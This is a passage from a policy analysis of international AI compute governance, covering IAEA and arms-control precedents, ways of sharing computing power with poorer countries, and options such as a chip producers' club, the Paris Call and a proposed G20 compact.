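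ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) reports that the IAEA's board put off reporting Iran to the UN Security Council three times. On 9 September 2026 the board voted to do so, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against. Both can veto any new Council measure, so the Council is unlikely to act, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

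The bombing damaged Iran's enrichment plants, but it left inspectors knowing much less. After the attacks, the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran that it aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month. By November 2026 it had been unable to check Iran's stock of about ten significant quantities for 17 months. Since June 2025 Iran has allowed inspectors into only a few undamaged sites, and they last visited one, the Bushehr power station, in September. The agency could not rule out that someone had diverted the material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

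This suggests a risk in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would allow members to bomb data centres as a last resort. A government that expected an attack could move its best chips first, since a thousand H100s with their servers would fit into a lorry or two. After the strike, the government would also have an excuse to keep inspectors out.

### How far does the nuclear comparison hold?

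Advanced AI chips, like enriched uranium, come from a small number of expensive plants that few countries can build. By Belfield's count, the chip supply chain is the more concentrated of the two. A regime that starts at the factory is therefore at least as practical for chips as for uranium.

The resemblance weakens once the chips are sold. The world has just over 415 nuclear power reactors, most of them run by closely supervised utilities. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, many of them to private companies that rent them by the hour to customers worldwide.

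Uranium for peaceful use also differs physically from uranium for weapons. Most power reactors burn fuel enriched to 5% or less, and weapons generally need about 90%. Getting from one level to the other takes time and equipment, and inspectors can measure how far a state has gone. By contrast, the same AI chips can run a model for customers and then train a forbidden one, with no change to the hardware.

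Chips age quickly, which helps inspectors in one respect. Plutonium from the 1960s still works in a bomb, while a chip loses most of its commercial value within several years, and many will break down. A hidden stock of old chips would fall steadily further behind the frontier, though better algorithms would partly make up for this.

The most serious difference between nuclear material and AI models is that models can be copied. A state that trains one dangerous model can run as many copies as its chips allow, whereas stealing enough uranium for one bomb yields only one bomb. The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take up about 140 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can send abroad in two minutes. Inspectors can sometimes recover stolen uranium, but if a compute agency discovered a forbidden model a month late, the copies might already be out of its reach.

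### For and against an "IAEA for AI"

The best argument for such an agency is that nuclear inspections have helped to contain a technology that many people expected to spread. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975. Nine have them today. The treaty is only part of the reason, since American security guarantees, the cost of a bomb and lack of interest also kept the number low. But the treaty gave governments a way to show their neighbours that they were not building a bomb, and AI has nothing similar.

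Rivals have also accepted closer inspection than Washington or Beijing would now consider. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside a plant in Utah. For 13 years they checked what left the gates. A chip registry would need almost exactly the same kind of inspection at packaging plants, and the two countries managed it without a world organisation. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it, so even good inspections at two factories did not settle whether the treaty was being kept elsewhere.

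Belfield argues that an International AI Agency could begin modestly and grow, as the nuclear regime did over decades. But Belfield says the case for such an agency would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or if developers learned to spread training over many sites. Both have since happened to some extent.

Another objection to the IAEA comparison is that the agency has never had to restrain the great powers. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states, which include the United States and China, offer inspections voluntarily, at selected facilities, and may withdraw material from inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded partly because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. An agency for frontier AI would have to inspect the strongest states first, since they have most of the chips.

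*International AI Institutions*, a review of 49 proposals for new AI bodies, warns that comparisons with agencies founded decades ago may understate how much global governance has changed. States now tend to extend existing rules and institutions rather than create new ones, and the United States increasingly prefers agreements that are not legally binding.

On balance, the nuclear regime is a good model for tracking chips from the factory and for stopping additional countries from building frontier AI in secret, but a poor one for controlling the two leading countries. For a treaty between those two, the inspections under the 1987 US-Soviet missile treaty are a closer precedent, because both sides gave up missiles and each could watch the other do it.

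## How could computing power be shared more fairly?

Countries that gave up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty got a promise of help with nuclear power in return. A compute treaty would need a similar offer, because it would require most governments to forgo building frontier AI, admit inspectors and report smuggled chips. Few of them have much AI hardware of their own.

### Where the chips are

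Customs records suggest that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving about 18% for all other countries, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) gives shares of 75% for the United States, 15% for China and 5% for the European Union. Its figures come from a database of large computing clusters that covers only part of the world's stock. In October 2025 the database listed computing power equivalent to 1,079,000 H100 chips in the United States and 79,000 in the other six G7 countries combined.

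Most countries have no AI data centre that outsiders can rent. Oxford researchers who mapped the public cloud found AI chips in only 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. In nine of those, the chips were suited only to running finished models. The United States had 26 of the 132 sites, China 22 and the EU 27. Brazil had the only sites in South America, and South Africa the only ones in Africa. Roughly 160 of the UN's 193 members therefore had no such site, though some have a few AI chips in universities or ministries. American and Chinese companies run more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, according to the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

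A country without its own chips can still use chips in other countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a machine's location does not determine who uses it, since a developer in Nairobi can rent chips in Ireland. But a country that rents chips does not control the supply. According to the NZ Herald, Vili Lehdonvirta, one of the Oxford researchers, thinks compute producers could gain the kind of influence that oil producers have had.

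### Four things to share

Proposals for sharing AI more fairly often run together four different things.

| What a country receives | What it can do | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Train or run any model the chips can handle | Nobody easily, unless the chips have locks |
| Hours of computing time on chips elsewhere | Train, adapt or run models within the operator's rules | The operator and its government |
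| Access to finished models | Use the models and build products on them | The developer and its government |
| Income from AI | Spend it on anything, including the other three | Whoever pays |

Many useful jobs need little computing. The UN's scientific panel found that AI models perform far worse in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Suppose a university wants to adapt an existing model with 70 billion weights to its national language, using a billion tokens of local text. By the rule of six operations per weight per token, this takes 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 290 hours on one H100 and less than a day on sixteen. Collecting the text and training the staff would cost far more than the computing.

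Running the model for a whole population takes much more computing power, because each additional user adds to the demand. A country that gets computing time only for training may end up with a model it cannot afford to offer to its people.

### What 1% of the world's chips would provide

A shared pool with one per cent of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025 would have about 200,000. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has about 1.7 million, so the pool would be about an eighth the size of OpenAI's.

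At 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100-equivalents, the pool would draw 200 megawatts, more than Barbados uses at its peak. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the pool could draw less. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gives a figure of over 10 gigawatts for 15 million H100-equivalents, and at that rate the pool would need at least 130 megawatts.

A pool of 200,000 H100 chips would cost $6.2 billion, before buildings and electricity, at the roughly $31,000 each implied by the treaty draft of Scher and colleagues. The largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute in 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment, so the chips would cost less than 1% of that.

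Dividing the chips would be harder than paying for them. The table compares three rules. The first gives every person in the world an equal share. The second is based on need and gives equal shares to the 92 countries that the UN classes as vulnerable because they are very poor, landlocked or small islands. The third is based on ability and gives each country one share for each AI cloud site it already has, which is only a rough measure of its electricity supply and skills.

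| Country | By population | By need | By ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 8,400 | 0 | 39,400 |
| India | 35,600 | 0 | 7,600 |
| Nigeria | 5,700 | 0 | 0 |
| Ethiopia | 3,200 | 2,170 | 0 |
| Barbados | 7 | 2,170 | 0 |

Dividing the pool by population would send more than a third of it to India and China and leave Barbados with less than one ordinary eight-chip server. Dividing it by need would give nothing to more than 200 million Nigerians, because Nigeria is in none of the three categories, while Singapore would qualify as a small island state. Dividing it by ability to use the chips would get the most work out of them immediately, but it would repeat the current distribution of computing power.

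A mixed rule would work better. Each of the roughly 160 countries without an AI cloud site could first get 100 chips, and the remaining 184,000 could be divided among them by population. Nigeria would then have about 12,000 chips and Barbados a little over 100. If countries received computing time instead of chips, one that could not yet use its share could return the hours for others to use and claim more later.

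### The proposed UN fund

The UN's main idea is a Global Fund for AI, which its advisory body recommended in 2024. The UN's *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) describes how the fund could work. Governments, foundations and companies would voluntarily contribute an initial $1 billion to $3 billion. A committee of donors, UN bodies and representatives of recipients would make decisions, with advice from independent technical experts.

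The money would go first to countries at the lowest of five levels of AI development, which typically have unreliable electricity, few specialists and no national AI plan. Over two to four years, the fund would bring a first group of these countries up to a minimum level of computing power, data, skills and ability to reuse existing models. Some payments could depend on results, as they do at the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002.

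If $3 billion were split equally among the 92 vulnerable countries, each would get about $33 million. A country that spent a third of that on chips could buy about 350 H100s. A few universities and ministries could do a great deal with those, but no country could build a frontier model with them.

The fund does not exist yet. Guterres set the $3 billion target in New Delhi in February 2026 (UN News, 2026). The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund* reports that he said in July he would soon present recommendations. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November he still described the fund as a proposal, and he leaves office at the end of December. 24 Chasa's *Бил Гейтс дава 1 млрд. долара* reports that the Gates Foundation has committed $1 billion over two years to AI for poorer countries. Nearly all of that is for education, health, farming and language data.

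The AI fund's weak point is its reliance on voluntary contributions. One option in the United Nations report is for large technology platforms to donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Even at the higher rate, reaching the fund's initial target of $3 billion would take $6 trillion of transactions. The report bases this option on an airline ticket charge for the health agency Unitaid, which has raised about $2.5 billion since 2006, less than the AI fund's initial target.

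A treaty could instead require owners to pay a fee. If they paid $100 a year for each registered H100-equivalent, about 0.3% of its purchase price, the 2025 stock would yield $2 billion a year. Based on Epoch AI's ownership figures, five American companies would pay 71% of that, so the plan would depend on Congress.

### Regional centres and reserved cloud time

A regional centre lets several countries share one large machine. They split the cost, one of them provides the site and power, and researchers from all of them apply for time. The EU already shares supercomputers this way, including Jupiter in Germany, which has 24,000 AI chips. The arrangement suits countries that could not keep a large cluster busy alone, but the host could cut off the others in a dispute unless the founding agreement protected their access.

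The UN supports a network of 27 centres of excellence in five regions, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). The network exists to exchange knowledge and build skills, so centres do not get chips just by being members.

Reserved cloud time would be quicker to arrange, since the data centres already exist. The United Nations report suggests that companies provide computing credits at cost or below market rates in exchange for access to new markets, and that a UN-supported service match the offers to countries that ask for them. A hospital or university would then log in like any other cloud customer.

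Credits also benefit the company that donates them. It can give away capacity that would otherwise stand idle, and a ministry that builds its systems on the company's cloud may find it expensive to leave when the credits run out. The fund could limit reliance on spare capacity and on a single company by buying firm reservations for several years from more than one provider, and by paying only for software that runs on any of them.

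### Joint laboratories

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the usual model for a joint AI laboratory. Its member states pay in proportion to national income and have one vote each. Their scientists share machines that no member state could afford alone.

*Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes a "CERN for AI" that would be the only project allowed to train models using more than 10^24 FLOP. Like CERN, it would be jointly funded and staffed, but it would be much less open, with closed buildings, an isolated network and security clearances. Member states would share in its decisions and in the benefits of models it judged safe, but they would get no computing time of their own. Whether they found this fair would depend on who could vote and how the laboratory licensed its results.

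Abecassis and colleagues instead propose that middle powers build frontier models together to compete with American and Chinese companies, in a plan published by Oxford University's AI governance initiative. They argue that sharing makes economic sense because the cost of training a model does not rise when another country uses it. They project that a leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028 and a single leading training run $6.6 billion. Ten members could split the cluster for about $2 billion each.

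The partnership would have a few core sites and spread some of the work over members' existing data centres. Members could contribute money, chips, data or staff, and might get licences in proportion. Everyone would have guaranteed access to the resulting models.

Pooling computing power would be harder than Abecassis and colleagues suggest. The EU plans five large centres with more than 100,000 chips each, which together might match or somewhat exceed what OpenAI alone already has, depending on the chips. Abecassis and colleagues also note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China, but that figure includes people who moved to California years ago and may not want to return. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, in *Access is Not Safety*, support the plan but concede that pooling produces no new chips and that nobody has shown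 that the newest distributed training methods work at the largest scale. The plan would also do little for the poorest countries, which have almost nothing to contribute.

### Sharing as the price of joining

Countries without chips can trade their cooperation for computing time by refusing to host hidden data centres, reporting smugglers, and voting for the treaty in the General Assembly. If the 1% pool secured the cooperation of more than 100 governments, its $6.2 billion cost would be modest. The pool should release computing time month by month, because a government that received all its chips on joining could keep them and leave.

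#### Article IV and the nuclear fuel bank

Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty calls peaceful nuclear energy an "inalienable right" of every member, and obliges states with the technology to help others use it. It does not specify how much help they must give or which technologies the right covers. Members have argued ever since about whether it includes enrichment, because the same machines can produce fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. Iran has long defended its enrichment plants as an exercise of this right.

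The fuel bank was meant to make such plants unnecessary. In 2006 the investor Warren Buffett offered $50 million through a charity, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, if governments added $100 million. They did, and the IAEA's board approved the bank in 2010. Several developing countries abstained because they suspected that rich states would use the bank to take away their right to enrich uranium. The final terms did not require any country to give up that right.

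Since 2019 the bank has held about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, enough for one full load of a large reactor. A state can buy some at the market price if its normal supply fails for reasons that are not technical or commercial and inspectors have no open questions about its nuclear material. Because the rules are written in advance, a supplier cannot easily block the sale for political reasons. No country is known to have used the bank, perhaps because the market works well, so the guarantee has not been tested in a crisis.

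A compute treaty should state how much computing time each member gets and what members may do with it. If it only affirmed a "right to AI", members would argue over whether that right included large training runs, just as countries have argued over what the vague promise in Article IV covers.

#### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, encouraged countries to join by restricting trade with those that stayed out. Members stopped importing the listed chemicals from non-members in 1990. Later they also stopped selling the chemicals to non-members, and restricted imports from those countries of products that contained them, such as refrigerators.

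The trade limits alone did not satisfy China and India, which were about to make refrigerators for hundreds of millions of people and wanted help paying to change chemicals. In 1990 members created the Multilateral Fund, with up to $240 million for its first three years if both countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund pays the extra cost of compliance, such as the cost of converting a factory to a safer chemical. Seven developed and seven developing countries sit on its executive committee, and if they cannot agree, a decision needs a majority of each group. Developing countries also had ten extra years to meet the early targets.

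Every UN member has since ratified the protocol, and the world has phased out about 99% of the chemicals it first set out to control.

The same combination would suit compute. Members would get computing time and a real vote on how to distribute it, while non-members could not buy AI chips. But poorer countries gave up nothing by switching refrigerator chemicals once somebody paid for the change, because the new refrigerators kept food just as cold. A country that accepts a cap on training would give up a possible AI industry, and access to other people's models would only partly make up for that. The trade limits would also put little pressure on China if it could make enough chips itself.

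#### COVAX

The World Health Organization and two vaccine alliances set up COVAX in 2020 to share Covid-19 vaccines globally. At first it planned to supply each country in proportion to its population, with enough doses for up to a fifth of its people and donors paying for 92 poorer countries. It aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered fewer than half of them.

COVAX raised billions of dollars, but rich governments had signed their own contracts with manufacturers earlier, and factories filled those orders first. COVAX also relied heavily on one Indian manufacturer, and when infections surged in India in the spring of 2021, exports stopped for months. Rich countries later donated surplus doses, but some arrived so close to their expiry date that health services struggled to use them. COVAX eventually supplied almost two billion doses before it closed in 2023. These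 saved many lives, though most came after the worst of the shortage.

A fund for AI would face the same problem if it tried to buy chips alongside companies spending $670 billion a year. American export rules could also stop a delivery, as India's did. Because money is not enough, the treaty should oblige chipmakers or cloud companies to set aside the 1% before they fill other orders, and the pool should draw on several countries.

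### The conflict between access and control

Sharing chips widely would weaken the limits that sharing is meant to make acceptable. In one place, the 200,000 chips could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks. If they were divided equally among the 92 vulnerable countries, each country's share could, in 13 days, reach the cap of 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose. Each share would draw only about 2 megawatts, well below the 10 megawatts at which satellites have reliably recognised data centres, so the treaty would be paying for 92 sites of the kind inspectors find hardest to see. Even the 350 chips that the UN fund might buy for each country could reach the cap in under three months.

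The usual answer is to share computing time on chips that stay in monitored data centres. Users send in their work over the internet. This makes it harder to run a secret project, because the operator knows who has computing time and can stop a job.

The pool would still need rules on how its hours are used. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 H100-hours. If the 92 countries shared the pool equally, each would get 19 million hours a year, enough for 27 such runs. The operator would have to limit how many chips one project could connect and check whether several small projects were really parts of a large one. This would mean monitoring customers' work, some of which may involve medical records or government files, so the privacy problems of inspection would extend to countries with no frontier projects.

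If a treaty set a high cap, such as 10^26 FLOP, the conflict would be much milder for now. A country with 2,170 H100s would need more than three and a half years to reach that cap, so the treaty could safely let members keep clusters of that size under light inspection. But as algorithms improved and the cap fell, the treaty would have to take back rights it had granted, and governments would resist that strongly.

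### Does hosted computing preserve dependence?

A country that receives only computing hours and model access still depends on whoever owns the machines. Europe experienced this dependence in June 2026, when an American order took Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Mythos 5, offline. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey recount that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had gained access to the model only ten days earlier. The US government did not lift the order until 1 July. A small state has little reason to trust a promise of hosted computing time if the United States will cut off even its allies.

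Owning chips would not make most countries independent either. They would still need spare parts, firmware updates and, after a few years, replacements, mostly from the same American companies. Even the partnership that Abecassis and colleagues propose assumes continued access to American hardware. Governments can choose whose AI models to use, but Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes the main choice today as one between closed American systems and Chinese models with public weights. Public weights at least cannot be recalled, so a country with a small cluster can keep running those models whatever happens abroad.

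A treaty could make hosted time more dependable by copying the fuel bank. It might reserve 20,000 of the 200,000 chips, keep them in two or three countries outside both blocs, and automatically release time on them to any member in good standing whose supplier had cut it off for political reasons. Each member could also keep a small cluster at home for hospitals and other essential services. But a reactor can run for years on fuel it has already received, while hosted computing stops as soon as the host disconnects it. The host countries would have to give up the legal power to disconnect members, and members would still have to trust them to comply.

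None of this would give poorer countries a say in how companies train the models those countries use, which Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey argue is necessary for safety. Votes on a committee like the Multilateral Fund's would give them influence over the shared pool, but not over the other 99% of chips. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told the November summit that foreign companies' models must be sold on the condition that buyers can shut them off in an emergency, allAfrica reports. That would protect Barbados from a dangerous model, but it could still lose access to a useful one. To guarantee access, the United States would have to give up the power it used in June 2026. It will probably do so only if it values other countries' help against smuggling and hidden data centres more than that power.

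## What could a smaller group of states do without a universal treaty?

A treaty among a small group of states could cover most of the world's compute. The United States and China could make an agreement and let others join later. The states that make advanced AI chips could form a club and sell them only to countries with adequate safety rules. Or middle powers could agree on standards among themselves and hope the United States and China eventually adopt them.

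| | US–China agreement | Chip producers' club | Middle-power coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI computing power on members' territory | About 82% | At least 72%, plus control over nearly all chip sales outside China | 18% at most |
| What members could check | Each other's declared sites, if both admit inspectors | Who buys chips and, with audits, where they go | Data centres at home, and models that companies agree to submit |
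| Likely reaction of states left out | Few objections until someone asks them to join | Hostility from China and from importers without certificates | Little resistance, because they can ignore it |
| Effect on a wider treaty | Removes the biggest obstacle, but settles the main terms before others have a say | Builds the registry a treaty needs, but encourages China to make its own chips | Supplies tested standards, but no leverage over the two leaders |

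The shares come from Epoch AI's estimates based on customs records.

### An agreement between the United States and China

OpenAI supported a version of this approach in May 2026. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026) describes a body led by the United States, with China as a member, that would develop safety benchmarks and share information about risks. China is unlikely to join an organisation that its rival leads from the start. So far the two governments have agreed only to talk regularly and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

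An agreement between only the United States and China would be simpler to verify than one with many members. Each country could send its own inspectors, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the 1987 missile treaty, so neither would have to trust an international staff. But American and Chinese companies also use data centres in other countries. The agreement would have to count that compute too, so it would almost immediately need states such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates to let inspectors in.

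The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how other states might respond. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to a disarmament conference in Geneva, leaving the article on inspections blank because they had not yet agreed on it. Over the next ten months, other governments obtained a stronger promise of peaceful nuclear technology and a duty on the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968. India refused to sign, and France and China stayed out until 1992, but most states eventually joined.

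A draft by two powers can become a nearly universal treaty if they are willing to change it. In a compute treaty, other states would probably ask for computing time and a vote on later amendments. This route would do the most for a wider treaty, but it is the least likely to begin soon because it depends entirely on the two governments that have so far refused to limit their own training runs.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

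A club of chip-producing states could start without China. The most developed plan is Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, which copies a rule in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty bars its members from exporting nuclear material to states without nuclear weapons unless the material will be under international inspection. Club members would likewise refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to states without certified regulation of frontier AI.

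The agreement would grow in four phases:

1. Each advanced AI chip gets a unique identity, and companies report every transfer to a shared registry. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough to begin: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
2. The registry adds a chain of custody, a record of who is responsible for each chip at any moment. If a chip disappears, the last recorded holder has to answer for it. Auditors check random samples at factories, suppliers and data centres.
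3. Members require new chips to have security features, which could include location checks and licences that expire.
4. Members stop selling advanced chips to any state that the proposed International AI Agency has not found compliant.

The first three phases would mostly tighten existing export controls. The fourth would change their purpose, because a country would lose access for lacking a competent regulator rather than for being a rival of the United States. It could regain access by passing an audit, as in Trager and colleagues' proposed scheme for certifying national regulators.

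Belfield argues that the threat would be effective because chips are hard to stockpile: a company that stops receiving new ones soon falls behind the frontier. This argument is persuasive for commercial developers, but less so for a government that wants one forbidden model and already has enough chips to train it.

The club would see from the registry who had bought chips and, with audits, whether the chips had arrived. To learn how the owners used them, it would rely on certified regulators and on the same unfinished methods of checking data centres that a universal treaty would need.

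The United States designs most of the chips, but it might itself fail an honest audit because Congress has not passed a law requiring the risk assessments and approvals that Belfield describes. Taiwan would then have to stop delivering Nvidia's chips to American data centres, which is hard to imagine. If the club exempted its most powerful member, importers could fairly say that the rules were about American power rather than safety.

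#### Whose consent does the club need?

Belfield identifies five governments that together control the supply chain: the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan. Japan is included because it supplies many of the materials and tools that chip factories use.

Losing some of these members would weaken the arrangement sooner than losing others. Without Taiwan, the registry could not track most chips from the factory. If South Korea left, Chinese chipmakers could quickly buy the memory they lack. If the Netherlands left and let ASML sell China its best machines, China would still need years to build a working production line around them.

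All five producers already restrict some sales to China, which Belfield attributes to shared concern about Chinese capabilities and to their alliances with the United States. These are weak reasons to refuse sales to friendly countries. Belfield expects Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both large buyers, to resent the agreement if they lack certified regulation. To give up income from these buyers, the producers would have to fear unsafe AI or want to stop a "compute haven" from undercutting their own regulated companies.

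Events in 2026 suggest that governments find it easier to form clubs based on trust than on safety rules. At their June summit in Évian, G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries or companies access to advanced American models, according to Boursorama's *Les dirigeants du G7 s'engagent à renforcer leur coopération en matière d'IA*. The scheme covers finished models, not chips, and its stated purpose is to help partners defend themselves against rivals such as China. Pax Silica, which already brings the five chip producers together, aims for secure supply rather than certified regulation.

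### What happens as China makes more of its own chips?

The club loses influence as China's chip production grows, though that production is still small in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make about 1.5 million AI chips this year, up from 800,000 in 2025. Because these chips are much slower than Nvidia's, their combined computing power equals only about 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia will produce the equivalent of about 23 million H100s, or 26 times as much.

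Other Chinese companies make AI chips too. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports that all Chinese makers together delivered 1.65 million chips, apparently in 2025, about twice Huawei's output that year. If Huawei still makes half of China's chips in 2026, and the other Chinese companies' chips are about as fast as Huawei's, China's total for the year would be about 8% of Nvidia's.

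Memory is the main bottleneck for Huawei's chip production. Epoch AI estimates that about 510,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year use foreign high-bandwidth memory that the company stockpiled or smuggled. Another 750,000 use a slower kind of memory that a Chinese supplier can make in quantity. Only 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year, and thinks Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it has only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory.

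SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend production ramp* gives a more optimistic view of China's capacity to make processors. It puts SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, enough for tens of millions of Huawei processor dies a year if SMIC made nothing else. The two estimates are compatible because a processor die has limited use without memory and packaging. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* also finds China's access to advanced processors, memory and packaging severely constrained. The club would therefore do better to monitor China's access to memory than its wafer production.

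For now, countries cannot easily turn to Huawei if the club refuses them chips. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* reports that Huawei's Eric Xu admits the company cannot make enough chips even for China, and says it does not yet plan to expand abroad beyond a limited number of customers. But Huawei wants to offer the world an alternative to American chips and is exploring markets including Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. If the club refused chips to many countries, Huawei would gain customers as soon as it had chips to spare.

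China's position is different because a frontier project needs only a small share of the market. At this year's rate, Huawei makes 100,000 H100-equivalents in about six weeks. Even 1% of Nvidia's 2026 output would be 230,000 H100-equivalents, enough to finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 13 days at the usual 40% utilisation. Training on Huawei's chips would probably be slower because their software is less mature, but not by enough to matter for a treaty.

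The Chinese developer DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times. Each chip has roughly half the arithmetic speed of an H100, so the site would have about 80,000 H100-equivalents and could complete the same training run in 36 days. DeepSeek plans to operate its models there, but the hardware could also train new ones.

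The club could therefore limit how many AI systems China runs, and perhaps how quickly it catches up, for the rest of this decade. It could not enforce a cap on training inside China. Belfield expected Chinese self-sufficiency to be years or decades away, which still looks right for the chip industry as a whole, but a government doesn't need self-sufficiency to build one large cluster.

China would probably see the club as another attempt to contain it. Belfield replies that the controls then in place cut China off completely, while the agreement would at least let it earn access to chips. The United States has since allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, so the club would have to offer something better than China can already buy. A credible promise of newer chips in return for inspections might help bring about a wider treaty. Without that promise, the club would give China more reason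 to build chip factories outside any shared registry.

### The Paris Call

Middle powers have little control over the supply of chips, but they have produced the most text. On 9 November 2026, President Macron hosted a meeting in Paris that ended with the Paris Call for AI safety and security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, and four civil society groups. A day later, Government.nl also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but left out Sakana AI, a Japanese company on the Canadian list. The declaration remains open to new signatories, which may explain the added governments.

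The American and Chinese governments did not sign the Paris Call, and neither did Google or Meta. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The participants promised to develop a common framework for evaluating models and to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. Governments agreed to offer whistleblowers confidential channels, and all participants agreed to share information about serious incidents. Developers promised to disclose known risks, to support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and to have a way to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use.

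That last promise comes closest to compute governance, since stopping a training run means stopping the chips it uses. But each company would decide when to stop and carry out the stop itself. The declaration does not cover chips, data centres or training compute, and it sets no shared limit on risk. Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power.

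Libnanews (2026) notes that the French announcement gave no timetable or sanctions, and the full text on Government.nl contains neither. The published versions also differ on verification. The Élysée and the Dutch government list it among the areas that urgently need results, while the Canadian version mentions only transparency, incident reporting and risk management. This could be an editing mistake, but governments that had agreed on a plan for verification would probably have noticed the omission.

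The Paris Call reaches much more compute through its companies than through its governments. OpenAI has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, and Microsoft is one of the five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute. If OpenAI and Microsoft declared their chips to the participating governments, those governments would learn more about American compute than they can through any existing treaty. The companies have not offered to do this, and the US government might object.

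Middle powers could more easily start with their own data centres. Canada, Norway and the Netherlands could register the AI chips on their territory and let one another's inspectors check the count at a few sites. This would cover very little compute, but it would show how long an inspection takes, what it costs and which secrets it exposes. The United States and China could study the results without conceding anything.

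So far such countries seem more interested in acquiring compute than in controlling it. Three days after the Paris meeting, Britain and Norway agreed to explore cooperation on hosting national computing systems and on new AI hardware. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also covers testing and international governance, but it creates no legal obligations and does not mention chip tracking. If middle powers pooled compute to build their own frontier models, as Abecassis and colleagues propose, they would have more influence but also more to lose from a cap.

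### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he wanted its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
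- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

None of these mentions chips or compute. The second could include a duty to report large training runs, and the third could include access to data centres, but Britain would have to propose both. Its AI Security Institute is due to publish draft standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. The drafts will be the first real sign of whether the compact will go beyond testing models.

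The G20 covers far more compute than the Paris coalition because its members include the United States and China. Japan, South Korea and the European Union are also members, so Taiwan is the only chip producer on Belfield's list that is not represented. The idea also has some support. At the November 2025 summit, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for a global compact on AI with effective human oversight, as The Telegraph India's *Modi urges global AI compact at G20 to curb misuse* reports.

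Burnham's model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small working groups agreed on principles that each country then put into practice, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). The method produced binding rules without a treaty. G20 leaders endorsed new capital standards for banks in November 2010, and American regulators adopted their version in July 2013. But every large economy had just suffered from the crisis, and bank supervisors already had the legal power to inspect banks. Most governments have no similar power over AI data centres.

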